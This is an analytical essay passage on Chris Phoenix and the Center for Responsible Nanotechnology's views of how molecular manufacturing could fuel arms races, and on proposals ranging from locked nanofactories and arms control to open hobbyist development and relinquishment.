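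### Trade and self-sufficiency

Treder argued that the world had relied on two safeguards against another world war, mutually assured destruction and trade, and that molecular manufacturing threatened both. Countries that need one another's goods have a reason to stay on good terms. Treder thought that reason would weaken if each country could make what it needed from local materials and cheap solar power. He also expected economic turmoil. China, for example, then relied on more than $40 billion a year in foreign investment, and he feared violent struggles if foreigners stopped buying its goods.

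Gubrud had made much the same argument. He added that trade would decline just as states became able to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space on a large scale. He thought disputes over who owned these places could divide even allied democracies.

Self-sufficiency could also remove reasons to fight. A country that no longer imports oil has less reason to go to war over it, and Phoenix wrote that abundance might reduce the desire for war if the resources were distributed wisely. Trade does not reliably prevent war either, since the European powers went to war in 1914 despite trading with one another. Treder's argument is more convincing about the transition, when old trading partners lose their jobs and markets before they gain the benefits of abundance.

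### A possible benefit for disarmament

Umbrello and Baum (2018), two researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, gave the most favorable assessment of the military effects. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, they doubted that an arms race was inevitable. They noted that only ten of some 200 countries had ever built nuclear weapons, and only two had run an open-ended race. They saw no comparable race in chemical or biological weapons.

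Umbrello and Baum also thought molecular manufacturing could help countries give up nuclear weapons. Most states now prefer precise weapons with smaller explosions, but these are expensive. If molecular manufacturing made them cheap, the United States and Russia might feel able to disarm, and other nuclear states might follow. They thought this benefit could be as large as the technology's help with climate change, because smoke from even a limited nuclear war could block sunlight and cause widespread starvation.

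The small number of nuclear states is weak evidence against Phoenix, since the difficulty of building nuclear weapons helped keep that number low and he expected nanofactory weapons not to share it. Chemical and biological weapons are a better comparison, but Hughes points out that the Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their biological weapons programs after signing the treaty against them. Disarmament also depends on politics. Gubrud expected a nuclear state behind in nanotechnology to keep its warheads or build more, and by 2020 Chyba described arms control between the United States and Russia as collapsing.

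Umbrello and Baum agreed with Phoenix that states would be more likely to use precise weapons than nuclear ones, but they weighed this against the smaller loss of life if deterrence failed. They worried more about rogue states and terrorists, who could build powerful arsenals small enough to hide, though better sensors might expose these arsenals. They thought this harm might cancel out the benefit of nuclear disarmament, but tentatively expected a net gain because few rogue actors want global destruction. Phoenix would have found this less reassuring because he most feared war between ordinary governments.

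### Would existing nuclear arsenals still deter?

Phoenix claimed that a country with nanofactories could survive a nuclear attack. In the 2006 essay he reasoned that it could scatter self-contained factories widely, keep fighting and rebuild quickly. A few surviving factories with enough power and feedstock could plausibly replace the rest, but his claim is much less plausible for the population, which he himself thought almost impossible to protect.

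Gubrud was more hopeful about protecting the population. He thought machines could dig deep shelters for everyone, perhaps in days, and a new transport system might empty the cities in a few hours. This would greatly improve the chances of surviving a limited nuclear attack, but an enemy with enough time could prepare a much larger one. Gubrud estimated that China or India could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with ordinary technology, and he could easily imagine millions with molecular manufacturing. He also expected early nanoscale machines to be especially vulnerable to radiation, and thought toughening them would reduce their performance.

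Nuclear winter creates another difficulty, which Phoenix did not address. A country with nanofactories might make up for failed harvests with the efficient greenhouses that Treder expected. But the smoke would also dim the sunlight reaching the solar arrays that CRN proposed to power the factories, which would slow rebuilding.

Nuclear weapons could still deter even if the factories survived, because the effect of a nuclear threat depends on what leaders value. A government that cared about its cities would hesitate to lose them even if it expected to win the war. A ruler who cared only about holding power might not, and Phoenix thought this difference in values could defeat deterrence.

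The more serious threat to nuclear deterrence is an attack that disables the weapons before anyone can fire them. Gubrud imagined insect-sized machines that slip into a country and sabotage its missiles, and seas so full of sensors that missile submarines could no longer hide. A missile defense normally has to stop almost every warhead, because a single one can do unacceptable damage. That is much easier if sabotage has already disabled most of them.

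Fear of the sabotage could cause trouble even if the sabotage were unreliable or impossible. Chyba argues that even an imperfect system for tracking mobile missiles would probably be destabilizing, because a country whose missiles were tracked might decide to launch them as soon as it received warning of an attack. A nuclear state that saw a rival building nanofactories could react similarly, by putting its missiles on higher alert or using them while it was still sure they worked.

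## His proposals for avoiding a race, and his change of mind

Phoenix regarded molecular manufacturing as inevitable, so he looked for a way to develop it that would give governments less reason to race or attack, rather than a way to prevent it. Between 2002 and 2014 his proposal changed from unrestricted research to tight international control, and then to open development by hobbyists and academics.

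### Research before regulation

Two months before CRN began, Phoenix (2002) argued in *Science, Nanotechnology, and Responsibility* that it was too early to restrict research because nobody could tell which discoveries would prove dangerous. His example was X-rays and radioactivity, which scientists discovered within about a year of each other in the 1890s. H. G. Wells soon put a "death ray" into a novel, and a cautious regulator would have worried more about X-rays. But X-rays became a medical tool, and radioactivity, after first curing cancers, led to the atomic bomb.

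Phoenix wanted researchers who found a danger to investigate it instead of stopping. Governments could regulate products, but he expected even that to work only for things that are hard to make and use, such as nuclear weapons. Regulation would work much less well for simple, portable, desirable things such as drugs, and he thought nanotechnology would quickly become easier.

Phoenix was most worried about ignorance. The United States had renounced biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept an active program, and the program's scientists dispersed after the Soviet collapse. He thought that if the Americans had continued their research, they probably still would not have used the weapons and would have been better prepared for a terrorist attack.

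This advice is flawed because a rival cannot easily tell defensive research from offensive research. An American biological weapons program, however cautious its purpose, would have given the Soviet Union another reason to continue its own. Phoenix's later argument about first strikes depends on this kind of suspicion. The problem may have seemed remote to him in 2002, because he thought no scientist would be able to design a nanotechnology weapon for years. But by December 2003, when Phoenix and Treder revised their paper on safe use, they thought research leading to advanced nanotechnology would probably need careful monitoring and control.

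### One program and locked factories

Phoenix suggested in his Federation of American Scientists article that the safest course might be a single international development program. Its members would jointly build the first nanofactory with strict technical limits, then distribute it widely. Every independent program would add to the danger, partly because its owners could leave out the limits. With only one program, no state could get ahead of the others.

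He saw that governments would resist "giving up some control in order to retain some control", and that a nation with an established program of its own would be less likely to join, which made the matter urgent. In *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT*, a release that Nanotechnology Now carried in October 2003, Treder said of an international administration, "We don't need it today", but warned that it might take as long as twenty years to set up and that the technology could arrive sooner.

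Even with an early start, the main difficulty is that the country most likely to win a race has the most to lose by joining the plan, and the plan fails without it. Phoenix said the plan would help arms control only if somebody restrained nations from developing the technology independently, but he did not say who would do it.

The limits inside the factory were easier to specify. Phoenix and Treder separated control of the factories from control of what the factories make. Anyone could own a personal nanofactory, which might be the size of a microwave oven, and use it to make another. But it would build only designs from a central library. Each design would carry a cryptographic signature, a code that outsiders could not forge, and the factory would reject any file without a valid one.

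The simplest version would have a fixed set of designs built in. Phoenix and Treder thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, and someone might take the factory apart and reprogram it. They preferred a permanent connection to a central controller. The factory would request permission for each job, report tampering attempts and disable itself if anyone cut the connection. If a model proved to have a security flaw, the controller could also switch off every factory of that model.

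Inventors could still work freely within limits. They would design with nanoblocks about 1,000 atoms on a side, which would be too large to do the molecular work of a nanofactory. Software could approve many simple products automatically after checking their stored energy, mechanical soundness and computing power. More powerful products would require an engineer's certificate.

The plan depended on wide access. Phoenix and Treder argued that withholding the technology would create a demand that "will virtually guarantee an uncontrollable black market". Once someone had shown that a nanofactory was possible, a second development project would be far easier than the first and far more dangerous. Phoenix was thinking of poor countries that lacked water filters, mosquito nets and computers. The United States had recently blocked an attempt at the World Trade Organization to provide them with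 affordable medicines, and he thought the same could happen with nanofactories. People who could not get the technology legally would have a strong incentive to steal it, copy it or break its controls. They would have less reason to try if they already had a factory that made nearly everything they needed.

This is convincing for people who want goods but much less so for governments that want weapons. A general who fears a neighbor's arsenal will not be content with a factory that is blocked from building one. The central controller might even increase his fear, since whoever runs it could shut down his country's industry. Phoenix and Treder expected national security to require limits on which weapons the factories could make, but they left the details, which would be the hardest part to negotiate, to later papers.

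Tampering is the other weak point. Phoenix and Treder thought designers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable", using techniques like those in smart cards and mobile phones. But an intruder has to succeed only once, because an unlocked factory can make more unlocked factories. If a billion households each own a factory, and each factory has a one-in-a-billion chance of being broken into during a year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 63%. If the number of unlocked factories then doubled daily, the intruder could have a thousand of them ten days later. When Cascio pointed out that copy protection stops ordinary users but not professional pirates, CRN answered that it would be premature to dismiss all regulation from above as ineffective, but did not explain how a nanofactory's controls would do better.

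### Arms control and inspection

CRN also proposed limiting the weapons by treaty. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Stopping the Nanotech Arms Race*, it argued that unless nations find some basis for trust, they will have no choice but to develop defensive weapons and probably offensive ones. CRN considered international arms control, with strict and trustworthy verification, the best alternative. The post was favorable to the idea but noted how hard it had been to set up international control of biological weapons.

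The comparison is fair. Like a biological laboratory, a nanofactory is small and has many legitimate uses. Phoenix thought that once weapons or factories had spread, inspectors would have to search almost everywhere. Nanoscale sensors might help. Foresight Institute's *Security Implications of Nanotechnology* quotes a rapporteur who believed they could strengthen enforcement of the chemical and biological weapons conventions. But a sensor small enough to find a hidden laboratory can also find a hidden missile, so a government might see the inspectors' equipment as preparation for an attack.

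The German physicist Jürgen Altmann worked out a much more detailed plan in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann 2005). He proposed that governments agree on limits before new weapons enter service. Researchers would first study the technology and its likely military uses. They would then judge those uses by their effects on existing treaties and the laws of war, on military stability, and on people, society and the environment, and finally design limits and ways to verify them.

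Altmann recommended limits in seven areas. Many apply to objects that an inspector could recognize. He proposed banning nearly all mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimeters, and scattered sensors smaller than several centimeters. He also wanted to ban space weapons and, if possible, armed autonomous systems. If governments would not accept a ban on armed autonomous systems, he wanted a human to at least make the decision to fire. Like Phoenix, he worried that a country could hardly tell a tiny robot spy from a weapon, especially if a rival had sent it in secretly before a war.

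The best argument for his approach is that it deals with weapons before many forces depend on them. Altmann also answered the objection that terrorists would ignore a treaty. He argued that they were unlikely to develop such weapons themselves and would more probably get them after advanced countries had built and exported them, so a limit among those countries would reduce the terrorists' supply. He thought the same point should appeal to the United States, which by his estimate spent four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined.

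Altmann took molecular manufacturing seriously as a possibility, but set it aside in this report for lack of space. James Lewis of the Foresight Institute, in a review of Altmann's later book quoted in the institute's *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, praised the book's study of preventive limits but called its description of molecular nanotechnology "very seriously out of date". Nanofactories would make the treaty harder to rely on. A government that decides to break an agreement today may need years to develop and build the forbidden weapon, which gives others time to notice, but with civilian nanofactories and a stored design it might need only a day. Altmann's long-term answer was very intense inspection rights and international criminal law, which would require states to give up a great deal of secrecy.

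### The doubts of 2006

In his essay for Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix wrote that governments as they existed would probably not give foreign powers such close access to their secrets. Without that openness, spying and hostile inspections would only raise tension.

He suggested that governments let their own citizens observe them and share the results with other countries. Citizens already move about their country and have less reason than foreign inspectors to look for targets, so their reports might seem less threatening to their government and more believable to its rivals. This could work between two democracies with a free press, but it would work badly where it was needed most, because citizens of a dictatorship may face prison for reporting a secret factory, and a rival would have no reason to trust their silence. A democracy that opened itself up while its opponent did not would only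 give away information.

The same essay considers a world in which one power uses sensors and weapons to stop everyone else from developing molecular manufacturing. Phoenix thought this could be stable, but that it would probably require oppressing civilians and crippling industry and science elsewhere. He also thought a government with almost absolute power and a permanent need to oppress would likely become disastrously corrupt. CRN told Cascio that developing the technology responsibly included preventing a monopoly by any nation, bloc or company. It added that even a "planet-wide dictator approach" would not be safe, because the people in power might be "insanely stupid".

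This is a problem for the single international program. Its administrators would answer to many governments instead of one, which is a real protection, but they too would have to stop outsiders from building nanofactories. If they succeeded, they would hold much the same power that Phoenix feared in a single state.

Phoenix recognized the problem in *The Need For Limits* (2006). He wrote that many plans for molecular manufacturing, including CRN's, assume some larger order such as the rule of law. That assumption fails if the technology is so powerful that "its users can make their own law". For example, in the 2003 design for a locked nanofactory, a failed attempt at tampering leads to immediate arrest, which requires a police force stronger than the person tampering. A government that tampers with its own factories would not face such a force.

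Phoenix looked for other sources of restraint and found none he trusted. He thought Enlightenment values had flourished while machines made each worker several times as productive, and might fade once automation made most workers unnecessary. He thought goodwill would not last, because people who see others cheat tend to join in. He also thought competition between leaders would probably end with one winner and massive oppression.

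The remaining idea was a most-powerful system that limits itself. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", an automated defense against dangerous machines, and others had suggested an artificial intelligence that would govern people. Phoenix had once proposed a government made up of people who accepted biochemical changes that would restrain some of their impulses. He admitted that all these ideas had problems. He had more hope for the writer David Brin's "reciprocal accountability", in which the powerful and the public can watch one another, and noted that democracies rarely fight each other. But reciprocal accountability needs continued public attention and a way to trace harm to whoever caused it. He was also unsure whether leaders would still listen to citizens whose labor they no longer needed.

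### Hobbyists instead of governments

By 2014 Phoenix had changed his mind about who should develop the technology. He told GiveWell that gradual, public work by hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government program like the Manhattan Project. According to the notes of the conversation, this was "a reversal from his previous position".

His three reasons were that the public path would not have a military component, would give society time to adjust, and would make it less likely that one country would gain a large enough lead to start the crisis he feared. A secret program, by contrast, could work on several parts of the problem at once and prepare product designs in advance. Outsiders might get no warning. They could watch for leading physicists and chemists who stopped publishing, but the government would not need scientists that prominent. Phoenix thought such a program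 might succeed in as little as ten years.

Phoenix's model for the public path was RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started in 2005 to design a plastic printer that could make its own plastic parts. A similar project could design cheap molecular tools that build more such tools, probably using DNA strands that assemble themselves. Phoenix saw a reasonable chance that, with a good start, the project could build objects about a cubic micron in size within five years, though without exponential manufacturing. Small motors would make it possible to build at that scale, and he thought this stage of the technology might last five to ten years. The tools would place billions of molecules a second. At a billion a second, with 100 carbon atoms in each molecule, making one gram would take about 16,000 years.

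He gave no date for a complete nanofactory on this path. It would need built-in computers, assembly lines and strong, conductive materials, and hobbyists would lack the money and coordination to produce one soon. Phoenix saw this slowness as largely an advantage.

Phoenix compares hobbyists with a new Manhattan Project, but not with the program he had recommended in 2003, which was international and subject to agreed controls. Even if hobbyists are safer than a secret national program, they may not be safer than the international one. His doubts in 2006 suggest why he may have stopped believing in his earlier proposal.

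Phoenix also wanted a group of experts to review the public path before anyone promoted it. They would check whether a secret program would likely lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous for hobbyists to develop at all. If the experts approved, a donor could hire a few scientists, such as a biochemist and a mechanical engineer, to design inexpensive kits for hobby groups. Phoenix did not persuade the donor he was advising to do this. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in *Atomically Precise Manufacturing* that it is very uncertain about the risks and benefits of speeding up the technology, and about whether policy research would achieve much while experts disagree about feasibility.

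### Would openness prevent a decisive lead?

Open publication would shorten the time between the first country to build a nanofactory and the second. Whether that helps depends on how fast the factories multiply. In the earlier example, the number of factories doubled every day and reached its limit of about a million after 20 days. If openness cut country A's head start over country B from two years to one month, A would still have all its million factories before B built its first. But if the factories doubled only every six months, a one-month head start would give A just 12% more factories than B.

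Phoenix's plan therefore gets most of its safety from slow growth, and openness adds little if growth is fast. Treder and Phoenix had already written in *Small Machines, Big Choices* that the time it takes to reach exponential growth is a major variable in the risks.

Hobbyists might keep the early stages slow, but they cannot guarantee that the last stage will be slow too. A government could read everything they publish, wait until only the expensive parts remained, and finish in secret with money and coordination that the hobbyists lacked. Something like this happened with nuclear weapons, which governments built in secret after the discovery of uranium fission became public in 1939. An open project would not replace military ones either. American University's *The Applications and Implications of Nanotechnology* describes secretive military research programs as already under way around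 the world.

Openness would also give more people the technology. In 2003 Phoenix had warned that molecular manufacturing would be "almost impossible to control" once many laboratories could afford to develop it, and openness leads toward that situation. Treder expected that many more nations might have the technology than have nuclear weapons, which would make regional wars more likely. Small groups would also be a problem because they are harder to deter than states.

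CRN had given a partial answer in the 2006 interview with Cascio. It thought even a thousand people or groups with access to molecular manufacturing would create a substantial danger of disastrous abuse, and a million or a billion might not be much worse. It argued that an open community would at least have many people working on defenses. This argument is plausible if defenses can keep up with attacks. But if attack is much easier than defense, as Phoenix believed by 2014, each additional person or group with access adds to the danger, and the extra defenders do not make up for it.

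He found some hope in the fact that people had not pursued many of the dangerous uses of biotechnology, and that gasoline had not become a major threat as a weapon, though anyone can buy it. But a person with a can of gasoline can burn down a house and can't use the can to make more, whereas a molecular manufacturing system could quickly make many copies of itself.

The public path thus seems to reduce the risk of war between great powers, if growth stays slow, but to increase the risk from small states and individuals. Phoenix had strong reasons to fear war between great powers more, but he did not estimate either risk.

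### Whether to build it at all

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed a simpler answer in an essay for *Wired* in April 2000. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of technologies that are too dangerous. He feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" (quoted in Howard, 2002, *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*). Joy's precedent was the American decision to renounce biological weapons, which Phoenix thought had left the country less prepared.

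Phoenix's assumptions strengthen Joy's case. If a nanofactory can copy itself and is easy to hide, the best time to control it is before anyone builds one, while the work still needs specialists and expensive equipment that governments can watch. Once a nanofactory exists, a single failure of control may be permanent. Joy also had little faith in defenses. He called a proposed shield against self-copying machines "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. A system able to find and destroy small machines anywhere on Earth would itself be a formidable weapon.

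The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?*, replied that attempts to block the research would make the world more dangerous. He argued that a ban would fail because it could not stop every group forever. It would mostly stop responsible groups, which obey the law and would otherwise develop defenses, so those who broke the ban would face opponents with no protection. Freitas noted that by late 2003 Joy himself was saying that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start".

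One of his historical examples is weaker than it looks. He quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argued that German missiles bombarded London, rather than British missiles bombarding Germany, because Britain had banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875. But the German army paid for those missiles, and the ban did not prevent the British government from funding its own.

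Freitas wanted the technology regulated. He compared it to aircraft, which range from paper airplanes that nobody regulates to ballistic missiles that treaties restrict to a few nations. He would ban machines that can forage and copy themselves in the open, but permit factories that cannot. A safe machine might receive its instructions from outside instead of storing them, and depend on an ingredient that it could neither make nor find in nature. Governments would also watch for violations and put defenses in place beforehand.

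This is a good answer to gray goo, and a ban on a specific kind of machine is much easier to justify than a ban on a whole field. But it does little about an arms race, because a nanofactory that cannot move, evolve or feed itself can still make missiles. In a 2004 paper that Freitas quotes, Phoenix and Drexler had already written that weapon systems were easier to build than runaway machines and more likely to attract investment.

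Freitas's advice on defenses could even make a race worse. He favored rapid progress by responsible groups and obstacles for "nations of concern". A government treated as one of those nations would see its rivals trying to gain a lead while holding it back, and it would have a strong reason to start a secret program or attack before the lead became decisive.

Phoenix agreed with Freitas that a ban would fail, but by 2014 he shared some of Joy's doubts about defense. If neither bans nor defenses are reliable, safety depends on slowing the technology down or giving governments less reason to use it against one another. Of the two paths he described to GiveWell, only the hobbyists' path might do either.
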